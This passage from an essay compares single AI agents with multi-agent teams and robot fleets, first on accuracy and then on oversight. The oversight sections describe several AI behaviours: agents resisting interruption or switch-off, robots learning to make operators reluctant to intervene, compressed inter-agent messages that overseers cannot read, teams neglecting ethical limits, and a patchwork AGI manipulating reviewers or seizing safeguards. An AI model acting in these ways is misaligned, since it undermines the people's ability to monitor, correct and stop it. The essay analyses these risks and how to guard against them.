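| 10 | €3.2 million | €6.1 million |
| 100 | €1.0 million | €5.5 million |

With a correlation of 0.3 between copies, ten copies are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only 3.3. For the same reason, spare robots don't help against a fault they all share.

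Voting can make a common mistake more likely to be the final answer. If five independent copies each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 84% of the time. But on a misleading question that each copy has only a 30% chance of getting right, the majority is right 16% of the time.

Discussion can make agents' errors more alike. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate exam questions, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. In an exploratory test, combining Llama with Qwen 2.5 lowered the correlation between the agents' results by 0.175 but improved the vote by only 0.3 points.

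### What a summary can lose

Members of a team usually see each other's work as messages or summaries. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to argue that this puts teams at a disadvantage. If Y is the correct answer, C is all the original material and M is a message written from that material, then

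I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is the same as for robots that share whole observations instead of short messages: an agent with the original could write the summary for itself, so its best achievable accuracy is at least as high.

Suppose a yes-or-no question about a 400-page contract depends on one clause. In a team of two agents, the first reads the contract and writes a summary that includes the clause 90% of the time. The second answers from the summary and guesses when the clause is missing, so it is right 95% of the time. A single agent that reads the whole contract perfectly is right every time.

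Real models don't read perfectly. If an agent with all 400 pages in front of it overlooks the clause 30% of the time, it is right only 85% of the time, and the team is more accurate. The inequality still holds, but it compares the summary with the original contract rather than with the part the agent uses.

The argument therefore favours one agent when the material fits into its context (the text it can take into account at once) and it uses that text well. Long or cluttered material favours a team. However, a single agent can also read a contract in sections and take notes, so a strong baseline should include this option.

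The inequality doesn't cover new evidence. An agent that runs a program or looks up a company filing adds information that wasn't in the original material. The inequality also doesn't account for limited computing. A model that already has all the facts it needs may still benefit from working on them for longer, and a debate is one way to do that.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the members work alone and a final step combines their outputs. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the members debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its members can also message each other directly. Every system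 had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than a lone agent.

| Tasks | One agent | Centralised team | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
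| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The last column overstates how well teams do, because it shows only the best team design, chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all tasks and the four designs, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

The agents' records help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one member could study the news while another read regulatory filings and a third looked at the company's operations. A lone agent went through these sources one at a time and covered less. In Minecraft, a lone agent asked to craft a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. The team assigned one member to the recipe and another to the inventory, but the recipe took a single lookup and everyone could already see the inventory, so only the third member did necessary work.

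The equal limit on steps didn't make token use equal. Kim and colleagues describe the token budgets as matched too, but their centralised teams achieved less than a third as many successes per token as the single agents. Average success was almost the same, at 46.3% and 46.6%, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial analysis could therefore come from extra computing, but a shortage of tokens overall can't explain the losses in Minecraft.

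Independent teams did worst. Kim and colleagues report that these teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' records. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% with one agent to 63% with an independent team.

Larger teams also exchange more messages. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. A curve fitted to the results suggests that ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for a single agent, but this is an extrapolation because the largest team tested had nine agents.

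The study's most practical suggestion is that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. Office tasks are an exception in the table, and the statistical evidence weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The software and command-line results also come from just 20 tasks per system, so individual scores could be off by 20 points.

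### When every agent has the same information

In the financial analysis experiment, team members had separate sources to explore. In many other experiments, every agent starts with the same question and can learn from its teammates only how they reasoned about it.

Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, then asked questions that require several facts in sequence. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and two versions of Gemini 2.5. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent came first or was statistically tied for first. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, a two-agent debate 38.0%, and a team that worked through the question in steps 37.6%. With 100 tokens, debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that is too few for either to reason usefully.

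Those ties do not rule out real differences. With a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on one set of questions when working alone and 66.0% in a debate. Part of that gap may arise because a lone Gemini agent tends to stop well short of its budget, while a team makes several calls and produces more visible reasoning under the same nominal budget.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that teams had an advantage. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and let each method use up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. Their best method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model answer, further copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a final copy combines the results.

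| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
| Majority vote of 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% |

The vote had stopped improving at about ten answers, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap. But mixture-of-agents beat the vote by only 27 questions in 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best setting for each method using its results on these same questions. Debate and mixture-of-agents have two settings and a vote has one, so the team methods had more chances to score well by luck.

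Extra computation helped most on hard questions. Averaged over all the methods, the largest budgets raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. An owner could free up a lot of computation for hard questions by giving easy ones to a single agent.

*PACE* reports nearly the opposite result on the same exam. With Llama 3.1 8B and 250 questions, a debate among five copies scored 56.7%, and a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. That difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the estimated score of a vote with the same number of tokens, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment couldn't test longer thinking, because this model has no thinking mode and used fewer tokens when asked to think more.

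In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act rather than answer exam questions. They ran one 7-billion-weight model, with its weights fixed, either as a single agent or as a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. An automatic search improved the written instructions for each role, and it was allowed the same number of model calls for the single agent as for the team.

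On 134 simulated household tasks, the team solved 103 and the lone agent 101. Nine were solved only by the team and seven only by the lone agent, so the difference could be chance. The equal budget covered only the search for good instructions, and in the final test the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. On 80 simulated shopping tasks, the team averaged 0.185 points out of 1 and the lone agent 0.245, though that difference could also be chance.

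The search ended with empty instructions for both the planner and the critic. Both still ran with default behaviour, but the critic never changed the executor's decision. Dylan and colleagues suggest that a model this small can't perform distinct roles. That seems likely, and if so, the result applies only to small models. The result also shows why researchers should remove one role at a time. Without that check, a team could appear to collaborate successfully even if two of its agents contributed nothing.

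### When each agent has part of the evidence

Communication can help most when agents know different things. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and must determine whether the sum is odd. One or two agents can do no better than guess, but all three can always answer correctly if they share their bits.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a less tidy version in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose one of four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Another six criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them.

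| Method | Correct choices | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 30 answers, each based on partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat the vote by a wide margin, but comparing only these two would overstate the benefit of communication. Random guessing would have scored 25%, and meaningless messages did slightly better than real ones. The agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases, and an agent almost never abandoned the wrong candidate when its four teammates backed that candidate. The meaningless messages may have helped by disrupting this agreement.

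One agent with all the evidence did far better than the team at about a thirtieth of the cost. If an owner can legally and practically put the evidence in one place, a single agent is worth trying before building a team. If the evidence must stay with separate owners, the team needs a procedure that makes each agent report its evidence before any agent proposes an answer.

### Why the experiments disagree

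Much of the disagreement over whether teams help comes from what they are compared with. *PACE* re-examines nine earlier studies that contain 516 team configurations. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they no longer led when compared with a vote among several answers. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than votes or baselines with a matched resource. The nine studies aren't a random sample, since six were designed as sceptical audits, so we can't infer from this average how often teams help in general.

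The studies also match different resources. Kim and colleagues match steps, Tran and Kiela match thinking tokens, and Dylan and colleagues match calls during the search for instructions. Differences in measurement could help explain the opposite results for mixture-of-agents. *PACE* counts every token that the model reads or writes, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimate computing time. A model reads text much faster than it writes it, and mixture-of-agents involves a lot of reading, so it appears to use more resources when measured in tokens than in time. The models also differed in size, and a larger model may be better at recognising which of several answers is right. Nobody has yet run both measures on both models, which would be a simple way to test these explanations.

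The agents' starting accuracy matters too. Suppose that in each round of discussion a wrong agent has a chance a of becoming right, and a right agent has a chance b of becoming wrong. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only when p is below a/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, but agents that start at 85% fall to 81%. The same discussion therefore helps a weak team and harms a strong one, which fits the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. A reliable outside check, such as a program's tests, can raise the threshold by rejecting changes from right to wrong. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same check.

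All these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models need less help with the same tasks, but people also give them longer and harder jobs, on which a single agent may again fail more often than it succeeds.

### The search of DNA databases

The largest deployments run far more agents than any of these experiments. In 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The search took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). Each task had one agent to do the work and a second to review it, and agents could open new tasks. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner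 genes and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a partner gene and a long series of DNA repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to the report, Anthropic's scientists gave only high-level direction for the search. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but the system's function is unknown.

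The search shows that hundreds of agent sessions can process a huge database in a day and find something worth studying. Anthropic published no run with a single agent, so we can't tell whether a team was necessary. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* mentions that an expert would need weeks or months for the same work. That comparison measures the value of automation, and one agent might have provided most of that value.

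The decisive observation came from one agent, which noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The ability therefore came from the model, and running many sessions gave it more chances to be useful. If each session independently had a 1 in 949 chance of making such an observation, 949 sessions would have a 63% chance of making at least one, whether a team ran them or one agent worked through them in sequence.

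A lone agent would take longer, though. At 200 tokens a second, an invented but plausible rate, it would need 12.5 days to get through 215.6 million tokens, 14 times as long as the real search. Saving time is the most likely benefit of using so many agents. The review step and the shared task list may also have improved the quality of the search, but one successful run isn't enough to tell.

Anthropic could compare a team with a single agent by repeating the search with the same model, database, tools and token budget in three setups: one agent that keeps notes, many agents that never communicate, and the full team. Biologists who don't know which setup produced which report would then judge the candidates. Since another discovery of this kind might be luck, the researchers could also hide the labels of some known rare enzyme systems and count how many each setup finds. Running each setup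 several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

### Task features that favour a team or one agent

| Feature | Favours a team | Favours one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the work | Large parts can run separately | Each step depends on the last |
| Material | Too long for one agent to use well, or held by separate owners | Fits in one context |
| Errors | Agents make different mistakes, or an outside test catches them | Copies make the same mistakes and persuade each other |
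| Success of one agent | Low, with separate parts to divide | Already high |
| Main constraint | Elapsed time | Money or tokens |

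## Overseeing, correcting and stopping a collective

Whichever design an owner chooses for speed or accuracy, someone has to be able to monitor, correct and stop the system. The designs differ in how many places that person has to reach to do this.

| Design | What overseers must inspect | Who can change its behaviour | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent | One policy and one log | Its operator | A switch on one machine |
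| Fleet with a learning centre | The shared policy, the pooled records and each robot's condition | Whoever controls the centre | A central command, plus a switch on each robot |
| Federated learners | The shared model, but not the participants' records | The centre, and each participant for its own copy | The centre can end the training; owners stop their own devices |
| Team without a centre | Every member and the messages between them | Each member's owner | A stop for every member and for all the work it has handed on |

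A learning centre gives overseers one place to inspect, correct or halt updates, but an intruder or an engineer's mistake there can also reach every robot. Without a centre, overseers have to make each correction many times, though an intruder may also have to break in repeatedly. The team is less protected against intruders if all its members run the same model.

The owner of a centre can reduce the danger by dividing the controls. The engineer who prepares an update shouldn't be able to release it alone. The stop command should also run on separate computers from the update system, so that an intruder who can send out new weights can't block the stop.

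### One incident, from detection to restart

Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to grip bottles of cleaning fluid too hard. It handles 100 bottles a day and cracks one in 2,000. We can compare a robot that learned the grip on its own with 100 robots that share it, either through a centre or by passing skills directly to each other. In the team without a centre, each robot has a different owner.

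The lone robot cracks a bottle every 20 days on average, so its owner may need months to see a pattern. The 100 robots crack about five a day. If they share a centre, the pooled records show on the first day that all the cracked bottles came from the same policy version. Without a centre, there is an 89% chance that no owner sees more than one cracked bottle that day, and each owner who sees one will probably blame bad luck. To spot the pattern that quickly, the owners would need at least a shared incident log, which is itself a small centre.

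Stopping the robots is harder than it sounds, because cutting the power is sometimes the most dangerous option. Engineers need several kinds of stop:

1. The robot accepts no new jobs.
2. It puts down what it is holding and parks.
3. It stands still but keeps its balance.
4. It loses power.

An arm above an empty table can be shut off immediately. An arm holding a cracked bottle should first put it in a tray, using a separately tested routine, since the suspect policy might crush it. A two-legged robot would fall over if it were shut off completely. In Humanoid's KinetIQ design, a separate controller handles balance, so an engineer could in principle shut off the movement model and leave the robot standing.

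A stop command also can't reach a robot that is offline. Suppose ten of the 100 are in a cold store without a signal. The centre can prepare by giving each policy version a permit that expires, say, 30 minutes after a robot's last contact. When the permit expires, the robot parks or switches to an older policy stored on board. This limits how long a bad version can keep running, but if the robots park, any network failure longer than 30 minutes stops the whole fleet. The older policy is the better choice where parked machines would block a road.

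In the team without a centre, robots have to pass the warning to one another. If every robot that has the warning passes it to one more each minute, all 90 connected robots have it within seven minutes. But a robot that comes back from the cold store the next day may pass the faulty grip on to robots that have already deleted it. Each robot therefore needs a lasting list of withdrawn skills. It also needs a way to check that a withdrawal is genuine, or someone could disable any skill by sending a fake one.

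Teams of language-model agents have a similar problem, because stopping the lead agent may leave its sub-agents running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for systems that track every task an agent has delegated, so that overseers can stop those too. It also calls for procedures for resuming safely if the stop proves unnecessary.

Repair is easiest with a centre because, after a rollback, its engineers can train a replacement on dozens of examples of cracked bottles. The lone robot's owner can roll back just as easily but may have only one or two examples to train on. In the team, some robots may have modified the grip since they copied it, so a single correction might not work for them all.

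Before restarting, every robot must check its surroundings again, since people may have moved things during the stop. A robot returning from the cold store must also request the current version before it moves. The centre can restart the robots in stages, as it would update them, whereas separate owners would have to agree on an order.

### How interruptions distort learning

An operator who keeps stopping a robot also changes what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going outside now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, which the person did not intend.

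Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which uses the best action available in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next), which uses the action the robot actually takes next

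Apart from the small discount that γ applies to later rewards, Q-learning gives being outside a value of 1 even when it rains, because carrying a box was the best available action. Sarsa's estimate also includes the forced shutdowns, so its value is 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible when its learned policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again. They prove that Q-learning has this property but Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it with a small change to the update after an interruption, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's normal policy instead of the forced one.

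The guarantee covers only what happens after unlimited learning, in a finite world where the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so no damage is permanent. The robot must also keep trying every action, and constant interruptions could prevent that, so the proofs let it ignore some stop commands. Under one schedule, it obeys with probability 1 − c/log t at step t. With c at its maximum of 1, the robot would ignore about 7% of commands after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this but leaves less room for exploration. An emergency stop on a real robot has to work every time, even if that means the proof no longer applies.

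Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends easily to policy search, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly. They also leave open the case of scheduled stops, for which the agent should prepare. Fleets have many of these, such as pauses for updates, and a robot holding a phone should put it down before one begins.

An agent can also resist interruption without having learned to from past interruptions. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that understands its situation well enough will by default resist being switched off, because its goals would then go unfulfilled. Orseau and Armstrong offer a counterexample, an idealised agent that is safely interruptible even though it learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. The example proves that a very capable agent need not resist interruption, but no computer could run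 this agent, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one that accepts interruption. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* treats the topic as one part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

### When one agent learns from another's interruptions

Making each learner safely interruptible isn't enough when there are several. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn rewards for arriving quickly and a penalty for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind, because he fears a crash. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, despite the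 penalty. When it snows, Adam is afraid to brake because Bob's car is so close, even though his brakes still work.

Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but its rewards changed because of what Adam did. A learning rule that corrects only for a car's own interruptions would therefore not fix the problem.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a property called dynamic safe interruptibility. To satisfy it, agents must keep trying every action in every situation, and, for a given situation and action, interruptions must not change the probability of any update to an agent's estimates. The definition concerns single learning steps because agents that learn at the same time may never settle on a best policy.

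Whether forcing one agent's actions changes what another learns depends on what the agents can observe. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. B currently prefers 1 and tries 0 in 10% of rounds, so A wins 10% of the time when it plays 0. Now an operator forces B to play 1 in 90% of rounds. B then plays 0 in only 1% of rounds, and A learns that 0 is nearly worthless. If A could see B's choices, it would keep separate reward estimates for "both play 0" and "A plays 0, B plays 1", and forcing B to play 1 would change neither.

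Agents that can't see each other's choices can instead receive a signal whenever an operator interrupts any of them, and discard the data from that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores the property. But a large fleet could lose a lot of data this way. If operators interrupt each robot in 1% of steps, two robots can use 98% of their steps, but 96 robots can use only 38%. Robots at separate tables could safely keep more data, because an interruption at one table doesn't affect the others.

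A learning centre can easily signal that a robot has been interrupted, because it already receives every robot's records. Without a centre, the robots have to broadcast each interruption to one another and rely on those broadcasts being accurate.

Deleting records carelessly creates a new distortion. The proof requires that, for a given situation and action, whether an interruption occurs does not depend on the outcome. If operators stepped in when bottles cracked and engineers discarded every interrupted attempt, the remaining records would contain hardly any cracked bottles, and the hard grip would look safe.

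The proofs also apply only to agents that see the full state and store their estimates in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks for later work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

Robot fleets go against this advice in one respect, because they are often designed to learn from interruptions. A policy that imitates an operator's correction learns what the operator wants it to. Penalizing each intervention, as Humanoid plans to do, is riskier. The policy can avoid the penalty by working better, but also by making people reluctant to intervene, as Bob's car did. Engineers who use such a penalty should check whether interventions are becoming rarer because the robots fail less often.

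### Ngo's comparison of a collective and a single AI

Stopping and correcting a system also depends on how it works internally. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) compares a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, with a collective of individually trained, generally intelligent AIs that together do just as much intellectual work. It compares them on interpretability, flexibility, ease of retraining and agency.

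Ngo argues that a collective may be easier to interpret than a single AI because its members have to exchange information in some standard language, while the parts of a single AI may develop private ways of communicating. Overseers could also limit how much the members send, to make the messages easier to follow. Donald Hobson, who proposed the cable-cutting test described earlier, replied that a tight limit could make them harder to follow. It might reveal what the members consider most important, but it would also push them to compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. For example, robots could report any of eight equally common situations with three binary digits, but an overseer who intercepted "101" couldn't tell which situation it meant without knowing the code.

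Hobson's objection seems right where training rewards short messages. Overseers could test for the problem by giving intercepted messages to a separate model and checking whether it can predict what the receiver does next. Even a readable message may carry information beyond the meaning of its words, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed. The members are also still neural networks, and their internals are as hard to inspect as before. In a fleet with a learning centre, Ngo's advantage mostly disappears, because the robots share what they learn through weights.

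Ngo also expects a collective to be more flexible, because its members can reorganise how they work together. Training fits the parts of a single AI tightly to each other. The tight fit probably makes the single AI more efficient, and Ngo compares it to a brain twice the normal size, which would do more than two ordinary people working together. Hobson saw no evidence that an AI's internal structure must be hard to modify. Flexibility can help oversight, because an overseer can insert a reviewer between two members of a team. But members who control their own organisation can also route work around the reviewer.

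Ngo considers a single AI easier to retrain, since engineers can train it on a new objective. When members of a collective are trained individually, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a joint result. Suppose one robot in a warehouse team starts learning to wait at a doorway. At first it waits at the wrong moments and delays the others, so the team's reward falls and the robot learns to stop waiting before the skill can become useful.

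This argument changes when all the members share one policy, because the centre can retrain that policy once and copy it to every robot. A fleet can then be nearly as easy to retrain as a single AI. The credit problem hardly arises for robots at separate tables, but it remains at the doorway, where the shared policy still has to learn from rewards that depend on several robots. The centralised training methods described earlier reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

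Ngo is least certain about agency. Members with different goals may work against each other, making the collective less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single AI. But competition between them could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. Disagreement does less to restrain a fleet of copies that share the same goal.

In the comments on *AGIs as collectives*, Wei Dai questioned whether less agency means more safety. Ngo reasoned that extreme agency is an important part of the main argument for AI risk, so reducing it should reduce the risk. Wei Dai thought that many separate routes could lead to a bad outcome and that most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe, agentic or not. Ngo replied that few of those other routes had received enough scrutiny to deserve much confidence. The cracked bottles support a modest version of Wei Dai's view, since a robot can cause an accident without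 having ambitions. But agency matters much more to the risk that an AI deliberately resists its overseers. Ngo concluded that safety would depend mainly on how engineers train the members, and that it is unclear which form is preferable under the same training.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

An overseer can't establish that a collective of separate agents is safe by testing each agent alone. Suppose a clinic uses two software agents. One can open patient records but can send messages only to the other agent. The other can email anyone but can't open records. Neither can leak a record on its own, but the first can pass a record to the second, which can email it to a stranger.

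*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that such a failure requires only three capabilities, with one depending on both others. Here, leaking a record depends on opening it and on emailing outsiders. If every capability depended on just one other, two safe agents would stay safe together, because anything the pair could do would already be possible for one of them alone.

Testing every pair isn't enough either. If the records are encrypted and a third agent holds the key, the three agents fail as a group even though every pair passes. Ten agents form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

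*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents modelled as programs that send each other numbers. It treats a system of agents as one bigger agent. For n agents, it gives a limit of Nⁿ steps, and if no dangerous program has run by then, none will. If N is 1,000, checking two agents takes up to a million steps, and checking five takes up to 10¹⁵. An overseer should therefore test the whole system, but can't expect to test it exhaustively.

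These proofs show only that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that this happens in practice. They compared single agents with organisations of agents on 12 tasks set in a business consultancy and a software team. The organisations met business goals better but followed ethical rules less well.

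The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. If so, a manager could help by repeating the limits in every assignment and having someone check the finished work against the original brief. Twelve tasks in two settings can't show how common the problem is, but they are enough to show that a team shouldn't be approved solely because its members passed.

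### When a group counts as one agent

A group may also pursue a goal that none of its members has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as one agent if a model that treats it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone changes the group's circumstances.

Their simplest example is actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward for each. The actor tries to get high predictions and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither aims for the reward itself. Suppose action A succeeds 20% of the time and action B 70%. The critic learns to predict 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor picks B. If an engineer swaps the two success rates, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to A. A single agent trying to maximise reward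 would behave the same way, so the pair passes the test.

This matters for oversight because an overseer who examined only the parts would miss the pair's incentive to influence the world. A standard analysis of each part separately suggests that neither has any such incentive.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent in any meaningful sense if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system and the high-level description keeps all the information on which the group acts. By this definition, a fleet with frozen weights isn't a collective agent, even though each robot reacts to what its cameras show. If the overseer counts the learning centre as part of the system, the policy does respond to changes, so the fleet might qualify.

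They then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. They compared this model with a baseline that always predicted the old levels.

| Voting rule | Error, country as one agent | Error, baseline | Improvement |
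|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting encouraged by payments | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the decision rule made the difference. The first result was almost mathematically guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of the same form as the model's, so the success with the median vote is more informative. The failure in the last row may be due more to randomness than to a lack of agency, since no model could predict which citizen would decide.

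The framework is harder to apply to robots and language-model agents because it describes systems that have settled into a stable pattern, and fleets that keep learning may never settle. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application. One use would be to check AI debate, an oversight method in which two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. If the two debaters act as one agent with its own goal, the judge can no longer rely on them to expose each other's mistakes.

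### The patchwork-AGI hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and their colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the same possibility on a much larger scale. Their patchwork-AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example of a financial report, one agent assigns the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. With enough such combinations, the network could do any task that people can.

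The argument is partly that most tasks don't need the most expensive model, so owners will buy cheaper specialists and connect them through standard protocols. A patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks. Some of its members could be people hired for narrow jobs. It might emerge without anyone noticing, because developers test individual models and no one is responsible for testing the network.

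The hypothesis assumes that single models will keep large gaps in their abilities, which looks less likely now than it did in 2025. But the safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose could be useful even if a single model gets there first, since people would connect many copies of it. They recommend four layers of protection around a controlled market in which agents trade services:

| Layer | Example | What it takes for granted |
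|---|---|---|
| Market design | Automatic brakes that slow or halt trading when activity surges | Agents can't learn to stay just below the trigger |
| Safety of each agent | Certificates, and a reliable way to stop each agent | Certified agents stay safe in combination |
| Monitoring | Searches for tightly connected groups that may form an "intelligence core" | Methods built for human social networks work on agents that copy and delete themselves |
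| Regulation | Liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power | Authorities can trace agents to their owners, and countries cooperate |

Tomašev and colleagues recognise several of these weaknesses. For example, they suggest keeping the triggers secret and changing them. They also acknowledge that many of the measures still need development.

The layers multiply each other's protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if half of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a flaw in an AI model that all four use for monitoring, about one event in 20 gets through.

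To be useful, a sandbox also has to let out things such as emails, payments or programs, any of which could help people or do harm. Tomašev and colleagues propose that people approve important actions, but warn that a capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. Safer agents may also cost more to run, so customers may prefer unsafe ones unless certificates are worth paying for. Owners could also keep their agents out of the market.

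The proposal has the same weakness as a learning centre. Someone must run the registry of agents, the brakes and the logs, and anyone who takes control of them could switch the safeguards off or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that the patchwork AGI itself might take control. They still think a network could be easier to govern than a single AI, because regulators can observe and slow down exchanges between agents more easily than reasoning inside one. That is plausible as long as the exchanges are readable, so Hobson's objection applies here too.

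### Who answers for a harm

Suppose the faulty grip injures a worker. A warehouse owns the robot, and a software company trained the shared policy on records from ten other customers. The worker would know whom to sue if one firm owned everything, but here each party can blame the others. The company may have tested the policy too little, a customer may have sent mislabelled records, or the warehouse may have kept using a withdrawn version.

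There may be no single customer whose action made the difference. Suppose the policy learns the hard grip once its training data contain 250 bad records, and each of the ten customers sent 30. Without any one customer's records, there would still have been 270, so each customer can truthfully claim that the injury would have happened anyway.

Tomašev and colleagues point to company law as a model. When a firm's employees jointly cause harm, the law can hold the firm responsible without first dividing the blame among them. They suggest similar structures for groups of agents, supported by logs that nobody can alter, an identity that links each agent to a legal owner, and compulsory insurance. They also propose that owners deposit money before their agents take on high-risk work, and lose it if an agent causes harm through malice or negligence.

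The comparison with a firm works well for a fleet with a learning centre. The company that releases the policy could compensate the worker first, then recover the money from a customer or the warehouse if it can show from the records that one of them was at fault. This arrangement seems fair because the company is the only party that can test an update, hold it back and recall it. It would also give the company a reason to keep good records.

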